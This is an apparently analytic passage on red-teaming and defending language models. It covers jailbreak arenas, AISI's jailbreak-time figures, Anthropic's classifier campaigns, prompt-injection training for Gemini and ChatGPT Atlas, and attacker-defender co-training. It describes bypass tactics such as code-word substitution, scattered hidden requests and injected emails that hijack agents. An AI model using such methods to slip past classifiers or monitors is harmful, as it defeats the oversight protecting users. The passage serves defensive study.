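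The formula assumes that the ratio of two attackers' odds of success is the same against every defender. In the invented table, attacker 2's odds are about 1.6 times attacker 1's against defender 1, 19 times against defender 2, and 1.5 times against defender 3. A rating would average these out and hide the most useful fact in the table, that attacker 2 found a way around the repair in defender 2. If that repair were later lost, the only sign in the ratings would be a modest rise in attacker 1's. Ratings are also relative. If every attacker and defender improves equally, no rating changes, so old versions have to stay in the tests for this year's ratings to be comparable with last year's.

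*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) introduces an arena where any attack program can compete against any defence program without either revealing how it works. They compete over a chatbot that holds made-up secrets, such as account numbers. In each round, the attacker writes a message, and the defender blocks it, allows it or rewrites it. The chatbot answers, the defender may edit the answer, and a language model judges the result. Because the arena has a list of the secrets, it can distinguish a real leak from an account number that the chatbot invented.

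Most tests record a blocked attack only as blocked, whether it was feeble or would have got everything. ACEA still sends the blocked message to the chatbot and scores the answer, but doesn't deliver it to the attacker. It also records what ended each round. The defender may have blocked the message or altered the answer, the chatbot may have refused unaided, or the attack may have succeeded. This gives two different measures:

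defence rate = share of rounds in which the attacker got nothing

attributed defence rate = share of rounds in which the defender blocked or filtered the attack

In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal filter had a defence rate of 100% but an attributed defence rate of zero, because the filter blocked nothing and the chatbot refused all 30 times by itself.

Shen and colleagues tested one attacker against two filter designs, each running on a large or a small model, with up to four chatbots behind them. When the chatbot ran on a small model, Ministral 3B, the attacker beat the minimal filter in 63% of rounds when the filter used the larger model and 70% when it used the smaller one. It never beat a three-stage filter protecting the same chatbot. With a different chatbot, probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, it never beat even the minimal filter. Shen and colleagues conclude that the choice of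 chatbot matters most. That is hard to tell from these figures, because switching to the three-stage filter also reduced the success rate to zero. But a developer that puts an old filter in front of a new model should treat the pair as a new defender and test it again.

The word "probably" is needed because the arena didn't record which model was behind each chatbot. Shen and colleagues inferred the models afterwards from request logs, and they don't name the judge model because the run files didn't record that either. Comparing rounds months apart requires a record of the versions of the model, filter, attacker and grader.

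Three runs of one pairing, with 30 rounds each, had success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If the rounds were independent and the true rate was the average of 13%, only about 1% of runs would have no successes. The rounds probably weren't independent, because the attacker received hints based on earlier rounds, so early luck could affect the rest of the run. A reliable figure therefore needs several complete runs rather than more rounds in a single run.

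ACEA doesn't calculate ratings, and there was only one attacker, so it couldn't be ranked against others. Shen and colleagues leave a systematic study across models and opponents to future work.

### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

When the attackers are people, the results lie on the diagonal, because the team attacking each new model has learned from the last one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published such results, measuring how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies calls expert time a rough metric and says the team is working on better ones.

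AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports universal jailbreaks in every system AISI tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But some models had become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The older one took about 10 minutes to break and the newer one more than 7 hours. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

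The institute's attackers had presumably improved in the meantime, so an unchanging team might have seen an even larger increase. But part of the increase comes from comparing a reused attack with a new one. The attack on the older system was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent developing it, whereas the 7 hours for the newer system include the time spent developing a new attack. The known attacks no longer sufficed, which is real progress, but this doesn't mean that inventing an attack became forty times harder.

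Two search times are also very little data. Suppose an expert has a constant chance of finding a jailbreak in each minute of work. If the two systems were equally hard to break, luck alone would make the newer one take at least forty times as long about 2% of the time. So the newer system was probably harder to break, but the true ratio of average search times could be anywhere from barely above one to more than a thousand. The evidence is slightly weaker if AISI chose this pair because the contrast was striking.

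Progress was also uneven. Davies said experts needed about 30 minutes to break one developer's latest model and five hours to break another's, and the gap between biology and other harmful topics on a single model was about as large. Models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk. But AISI found that some poorly defended closed models were about as quick to break, so openness does not fully explain the difference. A graph of expert time could rise steeply or hardly at all, depending on which models and topics it included.

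More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Using attacks from a public competition on AI agents, AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which is a correlation of about 0.31. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of the same strength in a later competition. Greater capability can also make a model easier to attack, if it can read a language or code that its monitor can't. AISI and Davies attribute most of the improvement to the money and effort developers put into safeguards.

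Later figures suggest that the best-defended models have become harder to break. In 2026, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, said his team takes on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is much longer than 7 hours, but it comes from a different team, and Gleave didn't say how many hours of work went into those weeks. People still find individual breaks in every kind of model. In Gray Swan's competition in late November 2026, which covered 24 models, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% succeeded against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

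### The dispute over lasting advantage

Whether attackers or defenders will stay ahead is disputed. Davies warned in December 2025 that the problem was not nearly solved, because the AI Security Institute's attacks had improved along with the defences. Davies thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries and expects attacks to keep getting more complex. Less than three months after the warning, the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automated part of the work of breaking the best-defended systems.

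Gleave spent a decade working on adversarial robustness and for most of that time thought attackers would keep the advantage. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about FAR.AI's leaderboard, Gleave says defenders now seem to have the advantage, at least when someone wants detailed help with a harmful project over many turns of conversation.

One reason is that such help is much harder to obtain than a wrong label from an image classifier. An attack on a classifier has to work only once, for an instant. A jailbroken model has to interpret the harmful goal correctly and keep working towards it for thousands of words, while separate monitors check its answers and perhaps its reasoning. Gleave finds it very hard to stop a jailbroken model from mentioning the harmful plan in its chain of thought. If limited to one safeguard, Gleave would pick a monitor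 that checks both the reasoning and the output.

Another reason is that the attacker has to get past several safeguards, and keep doing so. If two layers each miss 20% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of attacks get past both. But if both layers miss the same attacks, 20% still get through. Gleave says that even layers with quite different designs tend to miss the same attacks, and therefore prefers a few strong layers to many weak ones.

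Developers can also respond quickly by retraining a separate classifier, which is faster and cheaper than retraining the main model. A jailbreak then resembles an unknown flaw in ordinary software. An attacker can exploit it quietly for a while, but if they use it on a large scale, the developer will probably find and fix it.

Davies and Gleave disagree less than this suggests. Davies agrees that some safeguards have improved a lot, and Gleave agrees that a persistent, well-funded expert can still break every model. Gleave also expects attackers to work harder as models become more capable, because a successful jailbreak will be worth more to them. This seems to be the main difficulty for the optimistic view, because making a jailbreak take forty times as much work won't deter someone who gains a hundred times as much from it.

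The leaderboard is also weaker support for Gleave's view than the weeks of expert work, because it left out adaptive attacks, which worry Davies most. Still, the evidence favours Gleave on the narrow claim that closed models take more effort to break where developers have invested heavily in protecting them, even though attackers kept improving. That trend covers only a couple of years and mainly two companies, so it doesn't show that the advantage will last.

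Gleave's argument also doesn't apply well to prompt injection. A hidden instruction may succeed by making an agent do just one wrong thing, such as forwarding an email, which is closer to fooling an image classifier than to sustaining a long harmful conversation.

Requests with both good and bad uses are another weak point. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution about an incident in which one of OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had to use an open-weight model because the closed ones refused to help analyse the incident. Developers can block nearly everything that looks like dangerous biology without losing many customers, but they can't do the same for cybersecurity requests, because many of them look like ordinary programming.

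Attackers are far ahead on open-weight models. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release, and Gleave says that none has taken more than a few hours to jailbreak. The developer can't repair weights that people have already downloaded, so those copies get no new defences as new attacks appear.

This limits what even very good safeguards on closed models can achieve. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so that ability will eventually be available without safeguards. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still worthwhile because they delay this and give society time to prepare. Gleave takes much the same view of biology, where society could use the time to develop and make vaccines. In cybersecurity, organisations would have to use it to start installing software updates much faster, and Gleave has heard of hospitals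 that take more than a year to update their operating systems.

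## Turning discovered attacks into repairs

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair the safeguards after each successful attack. The repair may block only the reported prompt or address the weakness that made the prompt work.

### From a report to a repair

Suppose a red-teamer finds that the model in the earlier example names the murderer when a user asks for the murderer's letter home from prison. The developer first has to reproduce the attack, which requires the whole conversation and the versions of the model and filters used. It should run the attack several times so that it can compare the success rate before the repair, say 12 out of 20, with the rate afterward.

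The next step is to find the general weakness by changing one element of the attack at a time. If the attack still works when the murderer writes from a cruise ship instead of a prison, but fails when the letter has no signature, then it depends on the signature and not the prison. The model may have learned not to state who did it without learning that a character can also reveal the name.

The developer then generates variants that exploit the same weakness, such as a diary with the owner's name inside the cover, a luggage label or a wedding invitation. It might train a classifier on the diaries and labels and keep all the wedding invitations as held-out attacks. It also needs similar-looking harmless requests, such as one for a signed letter from a character in the user's unfinished novel. If the repaired version blocks the invitations and still writes that letter, the developer can deploy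 it and add the attacks to its regression tests.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar cycle for the Gemini assistant in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google collects attacks from its human and automated red teams, from outside researchers who earn rewards, and from public posts. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to someone. A program then generates variants of it.

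By changing a configuration file, Google can block a text pattern or restrict how the assistant combines its tools. It takes longer to retrain the classifiers, rewrite the instructions for the filters that run on language models, or train Gemini itself to ignore the new attacks. Google then simulates attacks on its apps with and without the new defence. Gavish gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how well these repairs work.

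Google keeps some of the generated variants out of training and uses them to validate the retrained classifiers. This is sensible, but if both sets derive from the same reported attacks, a good score shows only that the repair covers those families of attack, and other kinds may still get through.

### Blocking a class of attacks after one example

A filter that blocks the exact text of the reported prompt fails as soon as someone changes a word. A looser filter, such as one that blocks any prompt with "letter" close to "murderer", lasts a little longer but also blocks some innocent requests.

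In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) doubted that anyone would soon build a safeguard that withstands every jailbreak. They proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class each one belongs to. They tested how much a developer can improve a safeguard with very few examples of jailbreaks.

Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak strategies against three models, each behind a classifier that checked the user's input. They gave the defence as few as one successful example of each strategy. A language model summarised the strategy behind the example and imitated it for other harmful goals, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues updated the defence using these imitations and harmless chats, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions. For example, one strategy encoded harmful requests, and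 its altered version used a different code.

Of the five methods, retraining the classifier worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that worked) by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for the altered ones. Another method, which had a language model write text patterns to block, cut the success rate more than fifteenfold for attacks of the same kind. Its performance dropped much more than retraining's on the altered attacks, as one would expect from rules that match wording.

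Peng and colleagues also retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, and 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after training on the full set of variants. They had repeated the original examples until both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from variety rather than quantity. This is probably because a classifier trained on one prompt can learn to recognize any of its features, such as the prison or the letter, while a thousand variants have little in common except the trick itself.

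These results are encouraging, but nobody designed new attacks against the repaired classifiers. The evaluation was static because the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, and defences trained on known attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. The test of false positives was also rather easy, because the harmless chats used in training came from the same public collection as those used to count refusals. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped.

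Rapid repair also has to happen before the damage is done. Peng and colleagues expect it to work best where an attacker needs a jailbroken model's help over a long period, because the developer then has time to notice the attack. It is much less useful where one answer, or one action by a hijacked agent, can cause serious harm.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have been through several rounds of attack and repair, with published results for each. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation. Its "constitution" consists of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbid helping to purify restricted ones.

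A version of Claude without refusal training used the rules to write both harmful and harmless requests, along with answers to them. Anthropic added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. It also had a model write new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic then trained two classifiers on this material. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it. After each token, the second classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, so that it could cut the answer off partway.

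This method makes repairs convenient because Anthropic can respond to a new kind of threat by editing the rules and generating new training data, without waiting to collect real examples.

For the first red-teaming campaign, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 of them took an active part over two months. They had to find a universal jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of the participants' 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

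However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. A filter that blocks so much should be hard to get past. The campaign showed that the approach could resist a lot of skilled effort, but not that it could do so without refusing too many ordinary requests.

The red-teamers also found problems that better training data wouldn't have solved, so Anthropic had to repair its software and automated grader as well as its classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the best reports exploited the grader. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points because of their length.

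For the next version, Anthropic greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds for blocking and used smaller models as classifiers. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to distinguish from chance. It also raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. On a set of machine-generated jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them.

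Refusals fell partly because the classifiers' new rules covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is far below 44% but more than four times the headline figure.

### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the last two days.

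Anthropic judged that one of the four participants had a universal jailbreak. It considered another's borderline, because that participant had to give the model parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some of the other questions. The other two answered all the questions, but no single method of theirs worked for every question. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real poisoner would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers in response. On the other hand, Anthropic didn't announce the cash prizes until the third day, so the quiet start is weaker evidence of how the system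 would perform against people with a strong incentive.

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic asked for a single universal jailbreak in its first campaign. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Nine reports in that campaign did show such gaps, with substantial answers to more than six of the ten questions.

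Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, taking the 60% from their most successful red-teamer, but stress that it is only illustrative. The argument is reasonable for novices, but it works less well for a trained chemist who is stuck on two steps, or for anyone who can look up the missing answers elsewhere. Willison's objection seems right for them.

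### The redesign

One successful trick in the challenge replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words. Further testing showed that this exploited a general weakness in the output classifier, which checked answers without access to the questions. For example, a user could tell the model to call each character in a detective novel by the name of a vegetable, and then ask who did it. The answer, "the leek", would look harmless to a filter that checks only the answer.

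The testers also found that they could hide a harmful request in the input by scattering its pieces through a long, innocent text and having the model put them together. Attacks that combined the two ideas reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in another. Anthropic didn't want to rely on this loss as a protection, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that someone could find a version that reduced accuracy less. That was wise, since Zhu and colleagues later found much smaller losses in newer models.

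Training the output classifier on more coded answers would probably have helped only a little, because it lacked the information needed to decode them. Anthropic instead built an "exchange" classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers. Anthropic then reduced the compute by putting a small classifier in front of a larger one, and later replaced the small classifier with a probe on the model's activations.

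*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four designs. A high-risk break is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk breaks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
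| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the saving in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version. The probe needs almost no extra computing because it uses numbers the model has already calculated. It also tends to miss different attacks than the separate classifier does, so averaging their scores worked better than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers.

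The evidence on robustness is weaker. If the final design were no better than the first, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk breaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The rewards and the test questions also changed between campaigns. The times taken to find a universal jailbreak also suggest an improvement, but these data are just as sparse. Red-teamers found four for the first design, after an average of 27 hours, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the final design in about 1,700 hours. The best reason to believe the redesign helped is that it removed a weakness that people understood.

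Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the program did, using substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The automated attack in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, announced in February 2026, also beat the deployed classifiers. It cost $330, but its 660,000 queries set off many flags that monitoring across requests could catch.

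The improvement in false positives is also smaller than it first appears. Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but when it measured the older kind of system again for the new paper, the rate was only 0.073%. The drop from that rate is about a third, and the final design refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.05% covers all the traffic the system would have refused, including any requests that deserved refusal, so the actual false positive rate may be lower.

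### Training agents to ignore injections

Repairs are harder for agents, because attackers can put instructions in anything an agent reads. Shi and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked on Gemini 2.0. The team wrote a wide range of conversations in which Gemini used tools, such as one for retrieving email, and their automated attackers produced thousands of injections that made the model leak private information. For each injection, the team generated a response that ignored it and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini on these responses, and also used reinforcement learning.

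The training set included the email functions but left out the calendar functions, as a check that the model wasn't just learning about particular tools.

The team first replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections developed on Gemini 2.0, all involving tools absent from the training. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team then ran its attackers again, this time against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the success rates for stealing a passport number.

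| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that training reduced the attack success rate by about 47%, which is the average fall in percentage points across the table. But an attacker would use whichever method works best, and the training cut the best method's success rate roughly in half for email and by only about five percentage points for the calendar. The training was very effective against beam search, which adds strings of random tokens, but much less so against the other two methods, which write in ordinary language. The training and the tests also used the same three attack methods, so a new method might succeed even more often.

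The repair was more useful when combined with another defence, called Warning, which adds an instruction after the untrusted text telling the model not to reveal the user's private information. With Warning, tree search attacks on the calendar task succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the newly trained Gemini 2.5. Most of the protection evidently came from the warning. But such a warning could interfere when the user wants the agent to send a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues also suspect that Warning suits their simple tests, where an attack needs only one extra action, and would do worse against more complex attacks.

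They found no noticeable loss of general ability from the training, and take this as evidence against the common view that training on attacks always makes a model worse. They cite Gemini's score on a public chatbot leaderboard, where it matched other top models. The score is reassuring about conversation, but it doesn't show whether an agent has started to ignore instructions its user wanted it to follow.

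OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one attack that an automated red-teamer found. The attack planted an email in the user's inbox with instructions to write to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter instead.

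OpenAI's attacker could test each injection on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. This gave OpenAI a chance to find attacks before criminals did. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that had worked, and had released it to all Atlas users by December 2025. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, and said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

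An early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, discovered that it could insert text that imitated the target model's own reasoning. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that developers can suppress a whole class of attacks within months. GPT-Red's direct injections of all kinds succeeded only 0.05% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train the model, so that figure is less informative about other attackers. OpenAI also ran tests designed to detect needless refusals, and reports that the model's normal abilities were unaffected.

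### The price in blocked requests

A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer chooses the threshold for blocking it. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, the additional harmless requests blocked can far outnumber the additional attacks stopped.

If ten in every million requests are attacks, a filter that stops 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests would stop an average of 9.5 attacks and block about 500 harmless requests per million. A stricter threshold that stopped 99% of attacks but blocked 0.5% of harmless requests would stop an average of 0.4 more attacks and block about 4,500 more harmless requests. That might be worthwhile if an attack could help someone kill thousands of people, but not if it could only reveal the ending of a detective novel.

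The best repairs avoid this trade-off by giving the classifier better information. Anthropic's exchange classifier allowed fewer high-risk breaks per attempt than the earlier design and refused about half as much ordinary traffic. Red-teamers made that repair possible by showing what information the old classifiers lacked. An attack that leads only to another blocked phrase is much less useful, because attackers can easily avoid the phrase while the rule keeps blocking innocent users.

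Small increases in false positives can also accumulate. If every repair adds 0.02 percentage points to the refusal rate, fifty repairs add one percentage point, even though each increase looks negligible when tested alone. A developer therefore needs to compare the current system with both the previous version and a much older one, and to remove rules that are no longer useful.

A low overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than its separate classifiers did. If chemists and biologists sent 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of their requests. These are also the people whose work the model might help most. This is presumably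 why Anthropic later loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards.

A false positive does less harm when the user receives an answer from a less capable model, as happens with most blocked requests to Fable, than when the user receives a refusal. A developer that offers such a fallback can therefore reasonably set a stricter threshold.

Defenses for agents often interrupt users. Google's agent in the Chrome browser asks for confirmation before it visits a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, buys something or sends a message, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI advises Atlas users to check such requests carefully, stay logged out of websites when they can, and give the agent narrow tasks instead of telling it to deal with their email as it sees fit. This is good advice, but it takes away some of the convenience that makes agents appealing. Frequent confirmations may also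 become less effective if users get into the habit of approving them.

In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reported that experts consider the risks "a feature not a bug". An agent that pays invoices in its user's inbox has to act on text other people wrote, so a filter that blocked every instruction from a stranger would stop it from doing its job.

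## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

Most repairs begin after someone has found an attack. Co-training automates the cycle of attack and repair by training one model to attack and another to resist it, so that each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. Researchers hope the attacker will find unreported weaknesses and the defender will learn to resist them before anyone exploits them.

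### The objective

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe the contest as a two-player game with the objective

min over π_A of max over π_D of E[r(y_A, y_D)]

Here π_A is the attacker's policy, which gives the probability of each prompt it might write, and y_A is one such prompt. The defender's policy, π_D, gives the probability of each reply to that prompt, and y_D is one such reply. The grader's score, r, runs from −1 to 1, with harmful replies below zero and safe ones at zero or above. E is the average over prompts and replies.

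The attacker tries to minimise the average score and the defender tries to maximise it, so the game is zero-sum. If harm is −r, the defender minimises the harm that the attacker maximises. The earlier formula for vulnerability, V(D), covers the best attack against a fixed defence. In co-training the defence changes too, and the defender looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad.

### One round

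Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. Suppose it is training the model that won't reveal how detective novels end. A round starts with a seed request, such as "Who is the murderer?" The model gets the attacker's instructions, reasons privately, and rewrites the seed as something less obvious, perhaps a request for the murderer's signed letter home from prison. The same model then gets the defender's instructions, sees only the request for the letter, reasons privately, and answers.

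A separate model, WildGuard, labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. These labels determine the rewards, and reinforcement learning makes high-reward attacks and replies more likely.

Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker rewrites the harmless seeds to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses them. For example, it might ask for a signed confession by the murderer in a novel the user is writing.

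The main part of the defender's reward has two components. Let a be the stake for harmfulness and b the stake for refusing correctly.

| Request | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | a + b |
| Harmful | Safe reply that isn't a refusal | a − b |
| Harmful | Harmful reply | −a − b |
| Harmless | Safe reply that isn't a refusal | a + b |
| Harmless | Refusal | a − b |

The attacker gets the opposite of this reward, plus a bonus for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless ones harmless. Both roles also earn a bonus for using the right format. Oddly, a safe but cooperative reply to a harmful request, such as a letter signed by an invented character, scores less than a refusal.

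In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the harmless requests matter when training a filter that sits in front of a model. Their attacker disguised both harmful and harmless requests. The resulting filter let through 80% of the requests in a test set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A filter trained on undisguised harmless requests let through 59%, and one trained without any harmless requests let through only 25%. These last two filters caught more attacks, but catching attacks is easier for a filter that also blocks so many harmless requests.

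### One model or two

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74% to 37%. Training the same model against fixed attacks reduced the success rate only to 51%, so using an attacker that changed during training helped.

Self-play alone reduced the attack success rate to 27%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o on a test of general helpfulness fell from 37% to 21%. Adding ordinary conversations to the training restored the win rate to 38% but reversed part of the safety gain, raising the attack success rate to 37%.

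In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) used separate models for the attacker and defender because they expected opposite goals to pull shared weights in conflicting directions. An ordinary model often refuses to write attacks, so they first trained the attacker on examples covering 20 tactics, with the reasoning behind each one written out. They then alternated between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender.

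Both models learn by a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The learner makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. It stalls if every attempt gets the same reward, which happens in co-training whenever one side wins every time.

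La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, try to explain why sharing weights weakens the attacker. Let J_A and J_D be the average rewards of the attacker and the defender, and let η be the size of a training step. The gradient ∇J of a role's reward is the direction in which changing the weights raises that reward fastest. A step that improves the defender then changes the attacker's reward by about

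η × (∇J_A · ∇J_D)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and the step makes the attacker worse. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model settles into a compromise in which the attacker puts little pressure on the defender. The formula doesn't prove this, because it doesn't determine how strongly the gradients oppose each other. The two roles also get different instructions, which may let a large network keep them partly separate.

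Their experiments are more convincing. They froze the model and trained two small add-on modules, one for the attacker and one for the defender. Against the same untrained 7-billion-parameter model, the separate attacker succeeded on 24% of 100 harmful requests and Self-RedTeam's attacker on 9%. When the two systems played each other, the separate attacker beat Self-RedTeam's defender 18% of the time, and Self-RedTeam's attacker beat the separate defender 6% of the time.

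The benefit to the defender was less consistent. In models with 3 billion parameters, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 72% of the time against the separately trained defender and 89% of the time against Self-RedTeam's. In models with 14 billion, Self-RedTeam's defender did slightly better, with attacks succeeding 66% of the time compared with 71% for the separately trained one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the defender separately, because Self-RedTeam also retrains the whole model rather than a small module.

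Comparing such figures across papers is risky. For Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 49% on WildJailbreak, while La Malfa and colleagues report 73%. Their figures for the untrained model are close, at 86% and 90%. The 24-point gap between the two measurements of Self-RedTeam is as large as many of the claimed gaps between methods.

### Longer rounds and archives of attacks

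*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also uses two models, but with fewer, longer rounds. GPT-4o first extracted tactics from ten papers about jailbreaks. The attacker, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, applied them to 4,000 harmful goals. When an attack failed, the attacker analysed why and proposed a new tactic. The team trained the attacker on its successful attacks, then trained the defender to refuse the same prompts. The defender started as the Circuit Breakers model, which had already been trained to resist jailbreaks.

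The first attacker succeeded on 73% of goals against the original defender, and on 57% against another hardened model that it hadn't attacked in training. By the end, the attacker's success rate had fallen to 7%. These tests used 100 new goals and counted a goal as achieved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

The attacker had to change its methods. Fiction and role-play made up the largest group of successful tactics in the first round but less than 5% in the second, when abstract technical language and indirect questions replaced them as the main tactics. However, the 7% figure makes the defender look stronger than it may be, because the defender trains last in every round and the attacker never had a chance to respond to the final version. Wang and colleagues also ran only two rounds, which is few for a method they call lifelong.

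*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that read images. Its system, CEMMA, evolves the text that accompanies an image and leaves the image unchanged. It rewords a prompt, uses the structure of a successful prompt to improve a failed one, or finds how a successful prompt differs from a failed one and makes the same change to a third. When GPT-5 did the rewriting, the success rate of attacks on a fixed model rose from 39% to a peak of 79% within five generations.

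All successful attacks accumulate in an archive from round to round. The defender trains on the archive together with harmless data, so it keeps training on old attacks after the attacker switches to new ones. Another developer could also use the archive to train a different defence.

### Keeping the training stable

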